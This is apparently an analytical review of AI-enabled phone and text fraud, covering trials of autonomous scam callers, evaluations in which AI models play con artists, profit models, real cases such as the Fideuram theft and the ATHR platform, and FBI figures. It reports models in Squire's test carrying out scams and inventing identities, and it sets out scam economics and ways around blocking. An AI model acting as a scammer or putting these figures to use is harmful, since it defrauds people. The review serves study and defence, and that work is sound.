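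The study had 14 participants and no comparison call, so it gives no compliance rate and cannot separate the effect of the voice from that of the familiar number. However, it used a voice that the listener knew, which none of the larger trials did. The effect of a cloned voice on the people who know it best remains the largest untested part of the threat, and a test with a few hundred pairs would be inexpensive.

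### Tests with an AI in the victim's place

AI developers and government institutes mostly test for this kind of ability without a phone call and often without a human victim. Squire describes the best-known examples. In OpenAI's MakeMePay, two models talk to each other. One plays a con artist, and the other has just received an imaginary $100 and is supposed to spend it sensibly. The score depends on how often the second model pays and how much. The UK AI Security Institute has adapted the test to run on its own evaluation software. Google DeepMind's Money Talks also measures persuasion in a task about giving money away.

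These tests are cheap to repeat, so a developer can check whether each new model is better at scamming people than the last. They cannot establish how often people would pay, because the caution of a model playing the victim depends on its training and instructions. Among the trials on people, the one by Heiding and colleagues comes closest to a developer's own, since the team included researchers from Meta, which developed one of the voices tested. No developer or government institute appears to have published a trial in which a complete autonomous caller phones people.

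In Squire's own experiment, the free-furniture scam, how often the imagined victims paid depended heavily on the type of buyer. Three of the four types were trusting or could be reassured, for instance by paying half the fee in advance, and they paid in 87% to 92% of the conversations in which the seller went along with the scam. The fourth type, who did not want to send money to a stranger without some sign of the stranger's identity, paid in 21%.

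The instructions made this pattern almost certain, because all four buyers wanted the furniture and each had a written list of what would get them to pay.

In the conversations with the guarded buyer, some sellers made up an identity. One model, Kimi, invented a phone number in 16 of these conversations, and the buyer paid in all 16. But the buyer had no phone and could not call the number.

Squire's test is a better measure of whether models would carry out the scam than of whether people would fall for it. Eight of the ten models played the seller in almost every conversation. Grok refused every time, and Muse stopped to warn the buyer in nearly half of its conversations. Sometimes a model recognised the scam and still took the money.

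### From the laboratory to a real phone

The median success rate was 2% in the simulated voice and text attacks on companies that Verizon reported in 2026, while ViKing's success rate was 52%. Part of that difference comes from what the researchers counted. A success rate can be a share of all the numbers dialled, the people who answered, or the people who stayed to talk, and these can differ by a factor of ten or more.

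When Tu and colleagues made recorded scam calls to unwitting university staff, 148 people entered digits. That was 4.9% of the numbers dialled and 58% of the people who had pressed a key to hear more, the latter being close to ViKing's rate. The rate among everyone who answered lies between the two, since the 4.9% counts answering machines and the 58% leaves out most sceptics, who had already hung up.

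If only one number in ten led to a real conversation, ViKing's 52% would shrink to about 5% of the numbers dialled.

Live human callers can also persuade many people who have something real to lose. For example, 40% of Twente employees installed software for a stranger. ViKing's results with warned volunteers were in the same range, so the made-up secrets may not have greatly inflated its figures. Recordings do worse than live callers, presumably because they cannot answer questions or reassure someone who hesitates. If so, studies with human callers are a better guide to autonomous callers than studies with recordings, provided the software talks well enough.

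Asking people what they would do is less reliable than watching them. Right after people entered digits, Tu and colleagues' system told them that the call had been a test and asked whether the scam had convinced them. Of the 148 who had entered digits, 35 said yes, 37 said no and the rest did not answer. The scam worked on up to 4.9% of the employees if everyone who entered digits is counted, but on 1.2% if only those who said yes are counted. Some of those who said no had typed false digits, but others may have been too embarrassed to say yes.

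The gap can be larger when people are asked beforehand, as with the Dutch academics, none of whom expected to install software after a cold call. Heiding and colleagues' 16.5% may therefore be too low, since people imagine they would be careful on such a call. It may also be too high, because it counts everyone who was unsure, and because listeners who know they are in a study risk nothing by saying yes. Nobody knows which error is larger. The study's comparisons between stories and voices are more reliable than the absolute rate, because the errors probably affect all the conditions similarly.

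Real targets can also warn each other. Less than three hours into Tu and colleagues' experiment, the university's journalism school had noticed the scam calls, and it soon warned all its staff. At about the same time, the university's telephone office began blocking the calls because there were so many that they were using up its lines. The researchers had to negotiate to have the block lifted and then slow down to one call at a time for each version of the scam. The school's warning made no visible difference, since the school had less than 2% of the numbers, but a warning to the whole university might have.

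Laboratory volunteers have no colleagues who received the same call and could warn them. This matters more for an autonomous caller than for a human one, because its main advantage is that it can make many calls at once, and many calls to one organisation are easy to notice. Calls spread thinly over thousands of households would not be noticed in this way.

A better trial could use existing methods. Twente and Arizona State University, where Tu and colleagues worked, have both tested their own staff without warning, under the supervision of an ethics board and with an explanation afterwards. A company could do the same with a current autonomous caller, randomly assigning employees to a call from the AI or from a professional using the same pretext. Security firms already make such calls for clients. With 300 people who answer in each group, the trial could detect a difference of roughly 11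 percentage points, whereas ViKing's test against the hacker could only detect a difference of about 40.

No trial has measured whether these systems let more people commit phone fraud. Such a trial would compare novices using one of these systems with novices using whatever they could already get, with both groups trying to deceive the same kind of volunteer. Specialists built ViKing, the DEF CON system and the texting agent, so their results show what capable people can do with commercial AI but provide little evidence of what a beginner could do.

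### The trials side by side

| Trial | Form of contact | Stakes | Human baseline | Result | Form of uplift it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViKing, by Figueiredo and colleagues | Live AI phone calls | Fictitious secrets | One professional, 20 people | 52% overall; 40% against the professional's 50% | Success per call; cost per call |
| Heiding and colleagues | Recordings and transcripts | Hypothetical | Human-voiced recordings | 16.5% would or might comply; 36.1% for the cloned sister | Success per call; cost per call |
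| *Love, Lies, and Language Models* | Live text chat for a week | Real request for a harmless app | University staff with six hours' training | 46% against 18% | Success per victim in slow scams |
| *You Creep! It Really Worked!* | Calls in a familiar cloned voice | Simulated scam | None | No rate; 14 people | Success per call when the listener knows the voice |
| DEF CON contest, described by Carpenter | Live AI phone calls | Real information | One human team | 17 items against 12; 1,450 points against 1,500 | Success per call |
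| Squire | Text chat between two AIs | None | None | Buyer paid in 61% | Cost per attempt |
| Tu and colleagues | Recorded phone calls | Real personal data, which the researchers did not store | Recorded human voice | 4.9% of numbers dialled | None directly; a check on real compliance |
| Verizon's 2026 figures | Simulated voice and text attacks | Real staff, no actual theft | None | 2% (median) | None directly; a check on real compliance |

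## What automation does to the cost and scale of fraud

In the trials on people, AI callers did roughly as well per call as competent humans, so a fraudster would gain from them mainly through cheaper and more numerous calls. The expected profit from one phone line in one hour is

profit = (calls made × share answered × share that pay × average take) − running costs

- Calls made is how many numbers the line dials in an hour. It falls as conversations get longer.
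- Share answered is the fraction of those calls that a person picks up.
- Share that pay is the fraction of those people who end up losing money. It is far smaller than the compliance rates in the trials, because a password is not yet a payment.
- Average take is what the fraudster still has after cash-out. In the face-swap theft from Guo, for instance, it was at most 0.93 million of the 4.3 million yuan he sent.
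- Running costs are the hourly bills for the phone line and software, or for a human caller's wages.

Suppose a line dials 80 numbers an hour and people answer 15% of the calls, which gives 12 conversations. If each conversation costs 38.5 cents, the average for a scam attempt by ViKing, the line costs $4.62 an hour to run. If one in 200 people who answer pays and the fraudster keeps $136 from each victim, the line brings in 12 × 0.005 × $136 = $8.16 an hour. The profit is $3.54 an hour, with one victim about every 17 hours.

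The result depends heavily on the guesses. If only one person in 400 pays, the line loses 54 cents an hour, and it breaks even at about one in 350. Nobody has published the share of people who pay autonomous callers. The $136 is the payoff per successful phishing email that Heiding, Lermen and colleagues assumed in *Evaluating large language models’ ability to automate spear phishing*, based on an industry estimate. Abertay University's *Research underpins need for public awareness campaign to tackle AI-driven fraud* gives an average loss of £595 per deepfake scam call and credits the figure to the trade body UK Finance. Fraudsters may have kept much less than victims lost.

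### What researchers have estimated

Figueiredo and colleagues calculated from their bills that an average scam attempt by ViKing lasted 109 seconds and cost 38.5 cents, of which 28 cents went to the synthetic voice, 3 cents to the phone service, and the rest to transcription and the language model. The cost per secret, which is the cost per attempt divided by the success rate, was $0.50 among volunteers who had received no warning and $1.16 among those who had received the strongest one.

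Those figures exclude the cost of reaching people and of turning a secret into money. If one secret in 50 led to a theft, the calls behind each theft would cost $25 to $58. The warnings more than doubled the cost per secret, which would make a scheme unprofitable if its margins were as thin as those in the example, but would hardly matter to a fraudster who could empty a company's account with one password.

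Heiding and colleagues estimated hourly profits for the voices in their experiment with scam recordings. A human caller at US wages would lose $27 an hour. Three of the AI voices (Llama, OpenAI and Play.AI) would also lose money, while Gemini, Sesame and ElevenLabs would make about $1 to $3 an hour. The researchers estimated that the system cost $16,120 to build, and that earning this back would take 226 days of continuous calling with ElevenLabs, 282 with Gemini and 655 with Sesame.

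The $16,120 estimate is for 260 hours of a machine-learning engineer's time at $62 an hour. The earlier study by Heiding and colleagues gives the same figure for a tool that sends phishing emails, so it is only a rough guide to the cost of a voice system. A fraudster who buys a ready-made kit would not pay this cost.

The repayment times also assume a single line, but ViKing already had a master program that assigned calls to several workers, each with its own phone number. With 100 lines, the same build cost would be repaid 100 times as fast, in a little over two days instead of 226, or less than seven instead of 655. If the lines called for only ten hours a day, because few people answer at night, repayment would take between five and 16 days.

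The cost of building a system is therefore a weak barrier to anyone who can run many lines. But more lines help only if each one makes money, since a hundred lines using one of the unprofitable voices would lose money 100 times as fast as one line.

### What stands in the way of a hundred lines

In a ten-hour day, 100 lines like the one in the example would dial 80,000 numbers, talk to 12,000 people and find 60 victims, for a profit of about $3,500. Reaching those totals depends on several things that a better language model or voice does not provide.

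Most people don't answer calls from unknown numbers. In Hiya's *Eroding trust is crippling the voice channel*, 14% of consumers said they answer unrecognised numbers immediately, 28% reject the call and 41% wait to see whether the caller leaves a voicemail. The survey covered six countries between December 2025 and January 2026, according to Telecompetitor. In Pew Research Center's *Most Americans don’t answer cellphone calls from unknown numbers* (2020), 19% of Americans said they generally pick up.

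Unanswered calls are more expensive with human callers than with software, because a human is paid while the phone rings, whereas most of ViKing's costs arise only when someone is talking. If the share of calls answered in the example fell by half, the line would still make a profit of $1.77 an hour, down from $3.54. Some people also return missed calls. Tu and colleagues phoned 3,000 people, and 112 called back. An autonomous caller could have talked to all 112 without extra staff.

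Phones are also starting to screen callers. *My favorite iOS 26 feature has banished spam callers* (Blake, 2026) describes an iPhone feature in which an automated voice asks unknown callers who they are and why they are calling before the owner decides whether to answer. An autonomous caller can respond to these questions, unlike a simple recording, but it has to give its pretext to someone who is not yet on the line and feels no pressure to reply.

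Phone companies and call-blocking apps block numbers that many people report. Cisco Talos' *Insights into the clustering and reuse of phone numbers in scam emails* puts the median lifespan of a scammer's number at 14 days and describes scammers rotating through blocks of numbers to stay ahead of filters. Replacing 100 numbers every 14 days would cost about $250 a month at the $1.15 that ViKing's operators paid for each, so price is not much of an obstacle, though finding a provider that will keep supplying numbers may be harder. The kind of number matters too. In the experiment by Tu and colleagues, the same tax message may have fooled 12 of 300 people when it came from a toll-free number and 2 of 300 when it came from a Washington number.

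Commercial AI services can cut off a caller as well. ViKing relied on four companies, for its phone line, transcription, language model and voice. Any of them could have closed its account, which would have stopped every line that shared the account. A caller who runs the models on private hardware doesn't need the AI companies but still needs the phone company.

Calling on this scale also leaves patterns. The call-blocking company Nomorobo uses a "honeypot" of 300,000 formerly unused phone lines to spot mass calling. Its *Annual report 2025* (2026) says these lines received 75.9 million calls in 2025, or about 250 each. *Robocalls* (2026), a study of unwanted calls around the world, describes earlier research in which up to 66,606 such lines collected nearly 1.5 million unsolicited calls in 11 months. The researchers sorted the recordings partly by audio fingerprinting, which recognises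 repeated sounds.

Fingerprinting should work less well on autonomous callers, because a language model words each call differently. But the calls would still share a pretext, and perhaps a phone number or a bank account for the payment. A decoy that keeps an autonomous caller talking would cost the fraudster about $12.70 an hour at ViKing's prices, while playing a recording to it costs almost nothing.

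The last obstacle is the bank, where transfer limits cap what a victim can send at once and delays give the victim time to reconsider. Both reduce the average take. The fraudster also needs accounts to receive the money. If an operation received 60 payments a day and the bank froze each account after five, it would need 12 new accounts every day. Neither ViKing's cost per secret nor the profits in the email study include the work of collecting and moving money. If the operation couldn't get enough accounts, adding phone lines would bring in more victims than it could collect from.

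### Compared with cheap labour

US wages are a poor baseline for the labour cost of much phone fraud. Criminal call centres often operate in countries where labour is cheap, as Figueiredo and colleagues point out, and many workers in scam compounds are there by force.

The email study used an average US wage of $34.55 an hour and a global average of $2.25. If Heiding and colleagues' loss of $27 for human callers rests on the same US wage, each caller brings in about $7.50 an hour. A caller paid the global average wage would then yield a profit of about $5.30 an hour, more than any of the AI voices. Heiding likewise wrote in an online comment that a worker in the Philippines earning about $2 an hour would still be more profitable than the AI voices, though he expected this to change in the coming years.

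If it talked without a break, ViKing would cost $12.70 an hour, more than five times the global average wage. The synthetic voice accounts for 72% of that, so if speech synthesis became almost free, the cost would fall to about $3.60 an hour. ViKing's models are dated, so a system built today would probably cost less.

A compound that uses forced labour still has to pay to house, feed and guard its workers, who can escape and describe the operation to outsiders. Recruiting and training people also takes time, whereas a fraudster can copy a program in minutes. An operation that cannot find enough workers might therefore use AI callers even if each one earned less than a person. It could also use software for the opening conversations, most of which fail, and pass the few promising victims to its best human callers.

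AI already outperforms cheap labour at email phishing. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues sent phishing emails to 101 people who had signed up to receive targeted marketing emails, then estimated the profit from each method, assuming that 2.35% of clicks led to a $136 payoff.

| | Human expert | Fully automated AI |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients who clicked | 54% | 54% |
| Human time per email | 30 minutes | 1 minute |
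| Profit per hour at the US wage | −$31 | $66 |
| Profit per hour at the global average wage | $1 | $98 |

These are profits per hour of a person's time, while the $1 to $3 for AI voices is a cost per hour of calling, so the two are not directly comparable. Costs and revenue per contact are easier to compare. On these assumptions, an automated email costs 5 cents and brings in about $1.72, while a conversation in the phone example costs 38.5 cents and brings in 68 cents. The fraudster would need about 9,900 emails or about 55,000 phone conversations to repay the $16,120 build cost.

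The low cost of automated phishing emails is well supported. The Berlin AI institute BIFOLD describes a field experiment with 7,741 people in which automatic personalisation cost about 3 cents per email and produced 2.4 times as many clicks as generic phishing. The revenue is much less certain. The researchers found no credible conversion rate for fraud, so they used 2.35%, a figure from ordinary online marketing. At 0.6%, the automated emails lost $11 an hour at the US wage but still made $21 an hour at the global average wage.

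Email fraud gained so much from AI because AI took over the research. Collecting information about one person and writing to them by hand took the team about 34 minutes. In phone fraud, AI takes over the conversation, which costs more to automate. An operation that emails people a number to call, as ATHR does, pays only for conversations with people who believed the email enough to call.

### Smaller thefts and more people

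The cost of a conversation sets the smallest theft worth attempting. The table shows how much the fraudster must keep from each victim to break even, assuming callers have 12 conversations an hour and human callers pay the same phone charges as ViKing.

| Caller | Cost per conversation | Break-even take if 1 person in 200 pays | Break-even take if 1 in 2,000 pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human at the US wage | $2.91 | $582 | $5,822 |
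| Human at the global average wage | $0.22 | $44 | $439 |
| ViKing at its actual prices | $0.39 | $77 | $770 |
| ViKing with free speech synthesis | $0.11 | $22 | $216 |

A fraudster who would otherwise have to pay callers US wages could use AI to pursue $100 thefts that would previously have lost money. A fraudster with access to cheap labour could already pursue such thefts, and would gain only when AI conversations became cheaper than ViKing's. A shift to small thefts could be hard to see, because someone who loses $30 may not report it.

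Fraudsters also have less need to choose targets well when conversations are cheap. Squire, writing about text scams, notes that a fraudster still pays for every conversation, including those with people who never send money. The scheme therefore works only if the AI is very cheap, the targets are likely to pay or the payoff is high. A tenfold fall in the cost of a conversation makes it worth calling people who are a tenth as likely to pay. The fraudster needs less information about them and calls many more people. In the example, 100 lines would disturb 11,940 people a day to find 60 victims, and poorer targeting would mean more people disturbed for each victim.

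AI's cost advantage is greatest in languages that few low-paid workers speak. A fraudster who wants fluent Norwegian callers has to pay wages closer to Norwegian levels, so the relevant baseline is nearer to the first row of the table than the second. A language model and a synthetic voice cost about the same in any language they handle well. Calling countries in different time zones would also let the same lines operate for more of the day, closer to the round-the-clock calling assumed in the repayment figures.

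How well automated scams would work in other languages and countries is unknown. ViKing's volunteers all spoke English as their main language, Heiding and colleagues tested only US adults, and synthetic voices tend to be worse in languages with little training data. A synthetic caller with an odd accent might persuade fewer people but could still be profitable in a country where phone scams were previously too expensive to attempt.

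## What criminals are known to use, and what fraud figures show

If trafficked workers still cost less than AI callers, most scam operations are probably using AI to help their workers rather than replace them. Accounts from investigators and insiders mostly fit that prediction. There is good evidence that criminals use synthetic recordings, altered faces and AI-written lines. The main evidence that they use autonomous callers is that a product called ATHR is on sale, and it has no confirmed victims.

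### Voice messages from false officials

In May 2025, the FBI warned that impostors were sending text messages and AI-generated voice messages in the names of senior US officials. Many of the targets were current or former officials. The FBI calls the voice messages vishing, but it means voice memos. These do not have to respond to the listener, so they are at the lowest level of automation, the prepared recording.

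According to the FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025), impostors posing as senior officials usually made contact by text, on a subject the target knew well, and asked almost at once to move to an encrypted app such as Signal. There they might discuss trade policy, offer a meeting with the president or mention a seat on a company's board. Their requests included a copy of a passport, a bank transfer, and a code that would give them the target's contact list. A stolen contact list gives impostors new targets and the names of people those targets trust.

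The FBI traces this activity back to at least 2023 but does not give the number of victims or the amount they lost. Vicens (2025), in *Malicious actors use AI to pose as senior US officials, FBI says*, reported that the bureau did not immediately say how many people had received the messages. One sample text proposes a call on Signal, so some impostors may also have spoken live. The evidence of AI use is probably stronger for the memos than for any such calls, because recipients can save a memo and give it to investigators, but few people record their calls.

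### Cloned voices in large thefts

The largest theft attributed to a cloned voice so far appears to be the one at Fideuram, the private bank of the Italian group Intesa Sanpaolo, in February 2026. Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026) retells the story from the newspaper Corriere della Sera, which broke it. Fideuram's chairman received a WhatsApp message that seemed to come from Intesa's chief executive. It asked for urgent transfers for an international deal and claimed that technical problems prevented Intesa from making them. The chairman then got a call from someone who sounded like the head of a law firm's Italian branch, a man he knew personally. Emails that seemed to come from the firm supplied the account details, and Fideuram sent about €95 million abroad, mostly to China and Hong Kong.

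Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026) cites two unnamed people who said the fraudsters had used AI to copy the lawyer's voice. Both banks declined to comment. The public evidence that AI was used therefore comes from anonymous sources and one newspaper's reconstruction. A good human mimic on a poor line might also have succeeded, though a mimic would find it harder to fool someone who knows the voice.

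The reports do not describe who chose the caller's words. For a theft of this size, the most likely explanation seems to be a human using voice conversion. If the reports are right, a cloned voice fooled someone who knew the real one, which the large trials did not test. But the deception also included an earlier request that seemed to come from the chief executive of the chairman's own group, for an amount that was normal in such deals. The call appeared to confirm that request.

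The bank's controls then raised an alarm. According to il Giornale's *La voce clonata che ha ingannato Fideuram* (2026), a bank in China blocked and returned more than €40 million, and a court order froze another €13 million in Portugal. At least €36 million had already been converted into cryptocurrency. These figures leave about €6 million of the €95 million unaccounted for. Prosecutors in Milan are investigating one suspect, who lives outside Europe. A day later, il Giornale's *Con Whatsapp e l'IA truffate tre banche* (2026) reported similar frauds at two other banks, for €24 million and apparently €2 million.

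An earlier Italian case also seems to have involved a team of people. In early 2025, callers posing as defence ministry staff phoned wealthy Italians from what looked like government numbers in Rome, then passed the phone to a man who claimed to be the defence minister and asked for money to ransom hostages who did not exist. The Star's *Italian elite targeted by scammers using AI voice impersonation* (2025) notes that an Italian journalist had just come home from a prison in Tehran, which made the story timely. StratNews Global reports that the businessman Massimo Moratti sent nearly €1 million in two payments, believing that the Bank of Italy would pay him back. The authorities traced the money to a Dutch account and froze it.

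The minister said that the fraudsters had faked his voice, but Moratti was less likely to notice a poor copy than someone who spoke to the minister every week. At Ferrari, an executive became suspicious when a caller posing as the chief executive asked for a large sum for a deal in China.

Fraudsters have also stolen large sums from Italian companies without cloned voices, as far as the reports indicate. Il Giornale lists €18 million from the engineering group Maire Tecnimont and €5.5 million from the gambling company Sisal, and calls the cloned voice at Fideuram a step up from such cases. A clone may make this kind of fraud succeed more often, but the size and success of the Fideuram theft don't prove it.

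Calls to company help desks are poor evidence of voice cloning, because the technician often doesn't know the employee's voice. Persuading a help desk to reset a password doesn't by itself show whether the caller used AI.

Evidence that impostors use software is stronger in job applications. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), some applicants in online interviews have lip movements that do not match the sound, or can be heard coughing without appearing to cough. The FBI attributes this to disguised voices, possibly deepfakes. These impostors usually want access to the company's network, so the reported losses of almost $13 million probably miss most of the harm.

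### Human scammers with AI help

The most detailed account of AI in scam compounds comes from *Love, Lies, and Language Models*. Its findings on AI are based on 34 of the 145 insider interviews, which the researchers held from late 2024 into 2025. All 34 insiders reported using ChatGPT in their daily work. They were told to avoid Chinese models because the bosses feared surveillance by the Chinese government. Of the 34, 30 described using VPNs to reach ChatGPT.

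Workers used language models in three main ways. They pasted in a rough draft and asked for a particular style, such as that of an upper-class professional. They translated messages into languages including Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese. They also pasted in a victim's messages and asked for a reply. At least three quarters of the insiders also described the use of synthetic faces or voices, for example in the short video calls that "verify" a persona. Fewer than 35% described trials of further automation, in which a model varied the opening messages or helped one worker answer several victims at once.

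No insider described software that ran a whole scam, or the weeks of trust-building in the middle of one. The insiders said the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than the models.

The researchers nevertheless expect the scams to become fully automated as prices fall and police raids make compounds riskier. Their strongest evidence is how the work is divided. In one Myanmar operation of about 300 people, 87% of the staff opened conversations and built trust, mostly through scripted text. But all 145 insiders said that senior specialists took over to extract the money, because a mistake then could waste weeks of work. AI is therefore likely to take over that stage last, and it may include a live call to reassure a victim who is about to invest.

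The 145 insiders may not have known everything. Most of them, 115, were low-level workers, mainly trafficking survivors whom the researchers reached through charities, survivor networks and contacts in the field. They could describe their own work well but might not have heard of an experiment in another building. The other 30 were more senior and included AI specialists, which reduces this problem. The interviews also predate the newest voice models.

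In a more recent account, people still carry out the scams. Eric Huber, who investigates fraud gangs for TD Bank, showed software made for scam operations at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. *Research reveals how criminal gangs are using AI to improve financial scams* (Witts, 2026) describes tools that translate messages and suggest replies, and one that tracks each victim's progress and sets workers daily targets. One app, Editone, combines a victim's profile with a false persona and has built-in voice cloning. Huber stressed that the tools "help some poor person do the scamming" rather than automate it.

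Huber knows this market partly from years of monitoring criminal channels on the messaging app Telegram. Such monitoring shows what sellers offer more reliably than how their customers use it, and a gang that built its own autonomous caller would have no reason to advertise it. Still, if autonomous callers were already doing much of the compounds' work, they would probably be among the tools sold to scam operations.

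Some of the tools help criminals get bank accounts, a shortage of which could otherwise limit automated fraud. NASCUS's *AI Sends Global Crime Syndicates into Fraud Nirvana* (2026), from an association of US credit-union regulators, describes another of Huber's examples, a kit called ProKYC that defeats checks in which a new customer submits an identity document and a selfie. Benda (2026) told a US Senate committee in July that AI can also produce false identity documents and automate attempts to open or take over accounts. Neither source gives the number of accounts obtained with these tools, so it is unclear how far they have eased the shortage. Benda described generative AI as a layer that criminals are adding to their existing fraud infrastructure.

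### ATHR, an autonomous caller for sale

Abnormal AI's *AI Meets Voice Phishing* (April 2026) is the main account of ATHR, a platform on sale for $4,000 plus 10% of profits. ATHR emails targets a phone number to call and passes each call to either a human operator or an AI agent.

The agent follows a ten-section script. It tells the target about suspicious activity on their account, starts a fake recovery process and finally asks for a six-digit verification code. During the call, the operator can steer the target through fake login pages for eight brands, including Google, Microsoft and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. The pages capture the password while the agent gets the code, and many accounts require both.

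The AI agent conducts the whole call autonomously, but it seems to follow a more fixed script than ViKing. Abnormal's analysts identify the software that produces the voice but not the model that generates the words, and they do not report how well the agent handles questions outside its script.

The analysts describe screenshots of a dashboard with 243 interactions and 12 active sessions, and of a page that logs passwords as targets type them. They do not explain what counts as an interaction, or how many of the 243 involved the AI agent instead of a human. They do not identify any victims or report any losses. Some or all of the data could come from a demonstration for buyers.

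The report establishes that somebody has built the platform and put it up for sale, but it does not confirm that the platform's AI agent has stolen from anyone. The 10% commission suggests that the sellers expect their customers to make money, though it may only be part of the sales pitch.

The price would not deter a capable buyer. In 2025, the FBI received about 4,700 complaints about account takeovers, which it links to people posing as a financial institution's support staff. Reported losses totaled $359.7 million, or about $76,500 per complaint. A fraudster who kept a tenth of that average loss could cover the $4,000 and the commission.

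### What the FBI counts as AI

The FBI's annual report has the largest count of AI use in fraud. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received 1,008,597 complaints of all kinds in 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion. Of these, 22,364 complaints (2.2%) were labeled "AI Related", and they accounted for $893 million (4.3%) of the losses. Investment fraud made up $632 million of that.

A complaint gets the label if it refers to AI, which makes the figures too high in some ways. They presumably include people who lost money to a fake trading program advertised as AI, even if humans wrote the whole scam. They presumably also include people who only suspected that a voice was synthetic, and such suspicions are common. Each victim's whole loss is counted, however small a part AI played.

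The count is also too low because victims often cannot tell that AI was used. The FBI makes this point about investment fraud, where total losses were $8.6 billion. Cryptocurrency investment fraud cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025, and the FBI attributes these scams largely to criminal groups in Southeast Asia that use forced labour. If most of their workers used ChatGPT daily, as all 34 insiders interviewed did, then AI played some part, perhaps only translating messages, in several billion dollars of losses not recorded as involving AI.

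The AI label is also biased for impersonation, because the better the impersonation, the less likely the victim is to mention AI. People who notice that a caller's voice is synthetic will usually hang up, so those who pay are mostly people who didn't notice. Victims of a fake celebrity video can find out later, though, by watching it again or reading that the celebrity has disowned it.

| Crime type | Complaints mentioning AI | Share of all complaints of that type | Losses in those complaints | Share of all losses of that type |
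|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | 6.0% | $632.0 million | 7.3% |
| Employment | 691 | 2.8% | $12.6 million | 3.5% |
| Confidence and romance | 626 | 2.7% | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
| Tech and customer support | 574 | 1.2% | $19.5 million | 0.9% |
| Government impersonation | 260 | 0.8% | $7.1 million | 0.9% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | 0.5% | $30.3 million | 1.0% |

In business email compromise, a fraudster typically poses as an executive or supplier to redirect a company's payments. Business email compromise, government impersonation and tech support fraud all depend on a false identity, yet victims mention AI in at most about 1% of these complaints. Either fraudsters rarely use AI for these crimes or victims rarely detect it, and the figures don't show which. The table's percentages are also minimums, because about 40% of the complaints labelled "AI Related", with losses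 of $95 million, don't appear under any of the FBI's listed crime types.

The AI label does not distinguish a live call from an email, or a human with a cloned voice from an autonomous caller. Most of the losses seem to have little to do with live impersonation. The FBI's examples of AI in investment fraud are mainly written conversations and fake celebrity endorsements, although it also mentions video calls. Cryptocurrency was involved in 74% of the AI-related losses.

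A live impostor seems most useful in four types of fraud: business email compromise, tech support, romance and government impersonation. Their AI-related losses total $76 million, or 0.4% of all losses reported to IC3, which gives a rough estimate of the losses from live AI impersonation. The true figure could be higher or lower, because the total includes company frauds that used only AI-written emails and leaves out extortion, where a caller might imitate a kidnapped relative.

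The closest figure for cloned relatives is much smaller, at just over $5 million in reported losses to "distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a loved one in trouble. The FBI does not say how many of these scams used a cloned voice. The total seems low given that 36.1% of participants in the trial by Heiding and colleagues would or might comply with a sister's cloned voice. Fraudsters may rarely use the method, victims may rarely report small payments to the FBI, or the trial may have overstated compliance.

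Complainants aged 60 and over mentioned AI in 1.6% of their complaints, compared with 2.4% for everyone else. Fraudsters may use AI less on older people, or older people may be slower to recognise it.

The FBI's figures cannot yet show a trend in AI fraud either, because they do not include the AI label for 2023 or 2024. Total reported losses rose by 26% in 2025, but they had also risen by 33% in 2024 and 21% in 2023. Even if all of the $893 million was lost because of AI, it would account for only about a fifth of the increase in 2025. Complaints of government impersonation from people aged 60 and over nearly doubled in a year, from 4,521 to 8,628, but only 260 of the 32,424 such complaints from people of all ages mentioned AI.

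Many victims also never complain. IC3 receives fewer than 3,000 complaints a day, including those from people who lost nothing, while Gallup's survey suggests that tens of thousands of US adults lose money to scams each day. The figures aren't directly comparable, since Gallup includes scams that don't involve the internet, but the difference is large enough that a good deal of small-scale phone fraud could be missing from IC3's data.

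### What figures from elsewhere add

According to NASCUS, INTERPOL calculated in March 2026 that AI-enhanced fraud is 4.5 times as profitable as traditional methods. INTERPOL also reported a 54% increase since 2024 in the fraud campaigns it tracks.

INTERPOL's first figure covers AI-enhanced fraud in general, including written messages, where AI is already cheapest. It therefore doesn't necessarily conflict with the estimate by Heiding and colleagues that AI voices earn less per hour than low-paid callers. Large, well-organised gangs are also probably quicker to adopt AI, and they would earn more with or without it. The 54% increase could partly reflect better tracking.

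Figures from other countries are hard to compare with the FBI's because each body counts something different. The UK average of £595 per deepfake scam call, for example, is a small fraction of the roughly $40,000 average loss in the FBI's complaints about AI. This is mostly because the FBI's average includes investment frauds in which victims lost about $145,000 each, and because people are more likely to report a large loss to the FBI than a small one.

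Police in Hong Kong, Singapore and mainland China have instead described individual cases, such as the video-call frauds, which gives far smaller numbers. The FBI counted 22,364 complaints, while Chinese police knew of fewer than ten face-swap frauds in 2023. The two counts differ mainly in how much evidence they require, though they also cover different years, countries and crimes.

Italian payment statistics show the limits of national totals. Il Sole 24 Ore reports that the Bank of Italy counted 31,900 fraudulent bank transfers in the second half of 2025, worth €88.7 million, or about €2,800 each. The Fideuram theft, a few months later, was larger than that half-year's total. Adding it would more than double the total, and someone might wrongly infer a wave of AI fraud from one deception. By contrast, 10,000 automated thefts of €100 would add €1 million, or about 1%, which could easily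 go unnoticed.

The Bank of Italy also examines complaints from bank customers. Criminals used social engineering in 57% of those about stolen credentials, according to Il Sole 24 Ore. The figure includes fake text messages, phone calls and emails, and it does not show whether any of the calls involved AI.

To separate live impersonation from other fraud, investigators would have to record whether the victim spoke with the fraudster in real time, whether the voice or face was synthetic, and whether a person or a program chose the words. A victim can usually answer only the first question. The fraudsters' records would help answer the other two. ATHR logs each call with a transcript, a recording and the agent who handled it. Police who seized a server holding such logs could count how many people had spoken to the AI agent and how many had given it a code.

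## How a person or company can check who is calling

Victims rarely find out whether a voice or face was synthetic, but they can often verify the caller's identity. They can check the sound or picture, what the caller says, what the caller knows or can do, or the channel the call came through. Better imitation weakens checks on the sound or picture the most and barely affects checks on the channel.

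### Detecting synthetic sound and video

A detector is usually a neural network trained on recordings labelled real or fake. It gives each new recording a score and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Audio detectors measure fine details of the sound, such as how its energy spreads across frequencies from moment to moment. Video detectors look for visible seams, unnatural textures or missing biological signals.

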